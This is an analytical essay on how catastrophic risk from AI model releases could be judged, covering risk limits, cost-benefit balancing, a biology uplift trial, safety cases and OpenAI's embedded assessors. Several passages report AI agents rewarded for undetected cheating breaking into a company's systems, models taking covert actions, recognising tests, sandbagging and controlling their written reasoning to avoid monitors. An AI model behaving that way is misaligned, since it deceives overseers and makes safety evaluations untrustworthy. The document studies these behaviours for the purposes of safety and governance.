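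The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also thinks that most people would be appalled by the bargain, even if it serves their interests according to a formula. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but Häggström wants "a solid majority of the world's population" to consent before anyone creates superintelligence. He would not require everybody's agreement, because that would amount to a ban.

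A vote would respect people's actual preferences, but a majority could still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. If the AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk of death below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. So the world's population contains classes with different complaints, even though everyone faces the same danger. A developer with a duty to each class could not justify the launch to a healthy 20-year-old by citing the average gain.

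### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Anyone weighing the costs and benefits of a release has to decide whether to count those lives, and that choice can determine the result. Haggstrom quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom claimed that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. At that rate, a release with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction would be at least as bad as a trillion deaths, and no commercial benefit could justify it.

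Counting future people does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because the many future generations would live longer too. Waiting is also dangerous, since a pandemic or a war might end humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low.

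The other rules mostly ignore future people. Risk limits are based on deaths, so they leave out people who would never be born because of a catastrophe. A duty to individuals also tends to leave them out, because it is hard to say who has a complaint about never being born. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival therefore needs either a separate limit on extinction risk or a form of balancing that counts future lives.

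### Rules for the worst case

Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases, so it doesn't require probabilities. Sunstein rejects it as a general rule, but in the 2000s he proposed a catastrophic-harm precautionary principle that allows it in special cases. Under this principle, regulators should take special care over catastrophic risks even when they cannot reliably estimate the probability.

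In its mildest form, the principle only requires regulators to do ordinary cost-benefit balancing properly, by giving unlikely disasters their full expected value, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than she expects to get back. If a regulator were willing to pay $2 to avoid each $1 of expected catastrophic loss, the release that might kill 8 billion people would need benefits of about $21 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The strongest form is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It is for cases where the probabilities are unknown and precaution costs relatively little.

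Critics of maximin point out that almost anything could conceivably end the world. If probabilities don't matter, someone could block the release of a spelling checker by describing a chain of events in which it starts a nuclear war. The rule may also fail to favor either option when both could end in extinction. For example, releasing a model could cause extinction, but withholding it could leave humanity unable to stop a deadly pandemic.

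Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that a threat should count only if it is plausible, and Gardiner's version of the principle includes such a condition. A developer might treat a threat as plausible if experts can describe each step leading to the harm and tests show that the model can help with the difficult steps. The story about the spelling checker would not meet this standard, but an attack with an engineered virus might.

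The condition deals with absurd examples, but it reintroduces probability because somebody has to decide how unlikely a threat must be before a developer may ignore it. Weitzman's warning about cutting off the tail applies to that decision. A developer could also divide a danger into scenarios that are each unlikely enough to ignore. If it ignored every scenario less likely than 1 in a million, it could ignore a thousand separate scenarios that each had a 1-in-10-million chance, although the chance of at least one occurring would be about 1 in 10,000. The test should therefore apply to the combined risk.

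### Harm that nobody can undo

People can learn from most accidents, but not from extinction. A developer that may soon know more about such a danger therefore has a reason to delay release, even if releasing the model today would pass a cost-benefit test.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring benefits of $50 billion a year for ten years, but has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would eventually kill a million people, a loss valued at $13 trillion. A one-year test would be certain to reveal the flaw, and no harm could occur before the test ended.

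| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $370 billion |
| Wait for the test, then publish if the model is safe | $445.5 billion |
| Offer a hosted model now and withdraw it if it fails the test | $495.5 billion |

Publishing the weights now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is better by $75.5 billion. Hosting the model is best because the developer can still reverse its decision. Hosting would lose much of this advantage if the disaster could happen in the first year, or if the model could copy itself to other computers. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman that similarly finds that delaying a transformative technology can be the best choice when the harm is partly irreversible.

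Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people can die while a treatment is unavailable. A pause can be hard to end, and Bostrom worries that a temporary one could become a permanent ban. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a developer can say what it expects to learn, how long that will take and what result would lead it to release the model.

### Damages that no company could pay

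Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a catastrophe it cannot pay for. As Weil points out, once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. At $13 million per death, a million deaths would mean damages of $13 trillion. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, so damages for about 29,000 deaths would equal its entire value.

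In the 8-billion example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the whole company costs its shareholders $38 million on average, while the public's expected loss is about $10 trillion. If the release would earn $1 billion, the shareholders would expect to profit from going ahead even under strict liability, which nobody could enforce if everyone died.

Insurance would help only up to the largest sum insurers could pay. The United States capped the nuclear industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and also regulated the plants. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent a catastrophe. Where near misses are too rare for punitive damages to work, he accepts that governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines. A company that weighs only its own costs will leave out most of the loss from a catastrophe,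 which is a practical argument for a harm threshold even if balancing is the right way to judge a release.

### Which rule is stricter

How strict each rule is depends mainly on how much the release is worth and how many people it endangers. The table compares how high a chance of killing everyone each rule would allow for two very different releases.

| Rule | A product worth $1 billion | AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year |
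|---|---|---|
| Individual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British societal limit, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 80 billion |
| Balancing | About 1 in 100 million | 1.9% to 35% in Jones's model, and more if people live longer |
| Maximin, if only the release could cause extinction | None | None |

For a release with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, balancing is stricter than the individual limit unless the release is worth more than about $10 trillion. Almost all commercial releases are worth less than that. The individual limit is much stricter for a technology that might cure ageing, and it is also stricter when a few people each face a large risk, as the water company's customers do.

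A regulator that wanted protection in all these cases could combine the rules by limiting the risk to each person, setting a separate limit on the total risk of catastrophe from all releases, and still requiring the benefits to exceed the harms. Critics would object that such a system might block a technology that would save far more people than it endangered.

### The case that catastrophe is too speculative

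Others think extinction should play no part in release decisions. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing supporters of technological progress argue that the safety debate has paid too much attention to far-fetched ways AI could end humanity and too little to how people might misuse it.

The essay gives a more ordinary explanation for the alarming incidents of 2026. In the Hugging Face case, training had rewarded the AI agents for undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, switched off its standard safeguards and ran them in a poorly secured environment. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. According to the essay, every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, and there is no clear evidence of similarly dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

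The essay also finds the extinction scenarios inconsistent. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though hundreds of millions of people or more might die. According to the same study, AI might cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also build more warheads.

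The calculations in this section strengthen the sceptics' case, because they put the acceptable risk of extinction anywhere from 1.9% to 97%, depending on assumptions about money and longevity that nobody can test. A developer could use such figures to defend almost any decision. Withholding a useful model also deprives people of its benefits, and hiring security staff at water companies or screening orders of synthetic DNA would reduce the danger whichever model an attacker used.

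This is a good argument against letting an estimated probability of extinction decide a single release, but a less convincing one for ignoring the possibility, since that amounts to treating the probability as zero. Although the incidents happened during testing, the agents broke into a real company's systems. The good behaviour of today's commercial models is also weak evidence of how more capable ones will behave.

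The sceptics also accept that smaller catastrophes are a serious concern, and these are often enough to decide whether a model should be released. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 would kill about 30 million people. A 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one means 3,000 expected deaths, a loss of $39 billion. Someone weighing costs against benefits would refuse that risk for a product worth $1 billion, whether or not AI could cause extinction.

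## Whether the risk can be measured, and who should judge it

The 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic in the last calculation is invented, and a developer with a real model would have to estimate it. Someone weighing all benefits against all harms has the most to estimate, while a company applying a capability threshold needs only a test result. Test results are the easiest evidence to get, but they are the least informative about whether anybody will be hurt.

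### A trial in a biology laboratory

AI models outscore experts on many written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models also help beginners do practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

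The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing beginners' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

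The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they took about six days less. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

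A developer that wanted to release a model could accurately report that AI gave beginners no significant advantage, even without safeguards, while an opponent could just as accurately report that AI probably helps beginners and might more than double their success. The table shows how much this difference matters under two invented assumptions: that beginners would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI, and that deaths rise in proportion to success at a typical task.

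| Figure from the pooled analysis | Success multiplied by | Change in expected deaths | Value at $13 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.74 | 260 fewer | $3.4 billion gained |
| Central estimate | 1.42 | 420 more | $5.5 billion lost |
| Upper end | 2.62 | 1,620 more | $21.1 billion lost |

Someone weighing benefits against harms would use the central estimate and release a model worth $10 billion a year. A limit of 1,000 extra deaths would permit the release under the central estimate but forbid it under the upper one. A regulator that sets a risk threshold must therefore also specify which estimate the developer has to compare with it.

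The trial is weak evidence about today's models. The companies released two new ones before it ended, and the results came out six months later. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse, so more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

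### Forecasts that missed

Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. In a companion study, subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed 19% and 40%.

The forecasters may still have been right about how much AI helps. They expected it to multiply success by 2.25, which lies within the trial's interval. They more clearly underestimated how hard the work is, with or without AI. Both estimates matter for a risk threshold, because the number of successful attackers depends on how many would succeed without AI and how much AI helps them.

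*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if developers also protected their models and suppliers screened orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model had apparently reached it by April 2025. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how well beginners would do in a laboratory.

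The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's rough estimate for openly released models was 100,000. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people and Greenblatt was considering open models in particular. But a developer could cite either one. A model worth $100 billion a year would pass a cost-benefit test if it caused 1,200 deaths, valued at $15.6 billion, and fail if it caused 100,000, valued at $1.3 trillion.

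### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied "covert actions", which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They found these in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Training then reduced the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. However, models often became more aware that they were being tested, and this awareness can hide scheming without changing a model's aims.

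An invented example shows how misleading the lower rate could be. Suppose a model recognises four out of five tests and always behaves well in those. If it acts covertly in 0.4% of all tests, it does so in 2% of the tests it mistakes for real work. Its rate with real users would then be closer to 2%, five times the rate the developer measured.

A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company let several outside organisations read models' written reasoning, partly to look for sandbagging. This helps only as long as the reasoning reveals it, and GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

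Testers can partly avoid the problem by comparing a new model with older ones, since some of the error may cancel out. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. But if newer models are better at recognising tests, the comparison will understate their relative risk. The comparison also doesn't establish whether the risk from the older models was acceptable.

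### How a company can bend each rule

A company that applies a rule to itself can often get the answer it wants without lying.

| Rule | What the company could adjust | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The value it puts on benefits | Very little, unless the company publishes its figures |
| Disproportionate-harm duty | Who belongs to each class | Whether the members share an exposure |
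| Risk threshold | The assumptions behind its estimate | Whether another team reaches a similar estimate |
| Capability threshold | The definition of the threshold, or how thoroughly staff test the model | Whether the definition changed, and when |

A small change in the estimated benefit can reverse the result. In the version of the water company example where each user gains $4 a year, the model does $60 million more harm than good. If the developer valued that benefit at $6, the same release would count as a net gain of $40 million. An outsider would struggle to prove that a slightly more useful chatbot was worth $4 rather than $6.

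The documented cases mostly involve capability thresholds, perhaps because companies publish those and outsiders can compare versions. Williams and Freund describe one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 it replaced this threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year, and dropped its promise to provide that explanation. That same month, it said it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold.

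Besides the difficulty of acting alone, Anthropic's explanation is that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Later events fit this account. In November, when such a declaration no longer meant an automatic pause, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new threshold. But the prospect of stricter safeguards does not always deter companies, since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical even though that rating required them.

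OpenAI is also revising its thresholds as its models reach them. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI describes its new measures as part of a wider effort to tighten standards. Outsiders can check that claim only if they can compare the new framework with the old one. OpenAI more clearly narrowed its commitments when it removed persuasion from the 2025 framework. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from dealing with it.

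A company can also test less thoroughly. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Accounts also differ on who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. None of this proves that anyone distorted a risk estimate, but the specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed warned that companies might, intentionally or not, underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

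### Safety cases and reviews of risk reports

A safety case makes motivated reasoning easier to spot, because the company has to write down each claim and the evidence for it. OpenAI now uses safety cases, as Google DeepMind already did. Apollo Research's current work at OpenAI shows what such claims can look like. It is assessing four:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
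- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A critic can challenge each of these claims, which is harder to do with a general statement that a model is safe. But the argument can be weaker than it looks if it needs all four to be true. If the claims were independent and an assessor was 90% confident of each, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. The company's own staff also choose the claims and usually gather the evidence, so a safety case still needs an outside reader.

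Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Staff with ordinary clearance can read unredacted reports, and a third party checks each year that the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic says that no established organisations exist to review its reports more widely. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, and that in the meantime it is "grading its own homework".

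### The assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded assessors work inside a company, so they can examine evidence that it would never publish. After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot programme.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
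|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI decides which staff it may freely speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

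Critics say this falls well short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff.

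Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. Under Apollo's agreement, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can remove confidential information from a report but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

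An earlier exercise suggests that such access is useful even when limited. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses OpenAI had missed. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards in use, but the researchers did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. Apollo's terms on disclosure are better.

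OpenAI offers to pay outside assessors, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. An assessor that hopes for another invitation may still hesitate to publish a damaging report. A regulator could remove that pressure by choosing the assessor and charging the developer for the work.

The assessors can test some of OpenAI's claims about its models, but Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

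### Whether the people at risk should have a say

Even a perfect estimate would not settle whether the water company's customers should have to accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000. An engineer can estimate that risk but has no special authority to decide that other people must bear it. The developer has even less authority, because it profits from the release. This is the main argument for giving the people exposed to the risk a say in the decision.

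The customers would not need to understand machine learning. With a trustworthy estimate of the risk, they could judge whether saving each user $6 a year is a good enough reason to omit the safeguard. But nobody may know which utility is vulnerable, in which case its customers could not organise. Consumer groups or public health officials could represent the customers of small utilities in general and help set the limit before a company spends billions on training a model.

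The specialists in Schuett and colleagues' survey generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. OpenAI has said that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Opponents reply that regulators and the public know too little. The companies have the models, the code and many of the best engineers, and even expert outsiders struggle to keep up. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A government department with fewer specialists might block a harmless model because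 of a bad test, or approve a dangerous one because it did not know what to look for.

Governments know more than this suggests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the US and British governments with "deep expertise" in machine learning, national security and measurement. Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. They first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, then combined them with another kind of attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI has reason to flatter its government partners, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks for public institutions to test models before release, so the company can hardly argue that governments could never be competent to judge the results.

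Finding a flaw in a model is easier, however, than estimating how many people the flaw will kill, and neither governments nor companies have shown that they can make such estimates reliably. So if regulators know too little about a model, that is a better reason to give them access and staff than to leave the decision with the developer.

A more serious problem is that a government may also neglect a small group. The model's users far outnumber the utility's customers, so an elected official could easily side with the users. A fixed limit on individual risk, or a right to challenge the release in court, would protect the customers better than a vote. If nobody outside the company can decide on a release beforehand, the government can judge it only after something has gone wrong. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according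 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Findings that would favour numbers or judgement

Researchers could test whether risk estimates are good enough for a numerical limit by giving several independent teams the same evidence about a model. If the teams put each water customer's yearly risk between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 30,000, they would all place it below the British limit of 1 in 10,000, so the limit could be applied. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, whether the model met the limit would depend on which team the developer hired.

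Researchers should also check forecasts against results, because teams that agree could all be making the same mistake. Numerical rules would be easier to defend if forecasters accurately predicted the next few laboratory trials, if scores on written tests reliably indicated how much each new generation of models helped beginners, or if models behaved the same way with real users as in tests. If larger trials keep producing ambiguous results, or finish only after the models they tested are out of date, decision-makers will have to rely more on judgement about particular safeguards and methods of attack.

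Who should judge the risk also depends on evidence about developers' honesty. If embedded assessors regularly found that developers' private estimates matched their published ones, there would be less reason to take release decisions away from developers. If assessors found that estimates tended to fall just below the applicable limit, a simple limit set and checked by outsiders would be safer than a sophisticated one that developers applied to themselves. If the estimates were also too unreliable for any limit to work, someone would still have to use judgement, and that should be someone other than the developer.
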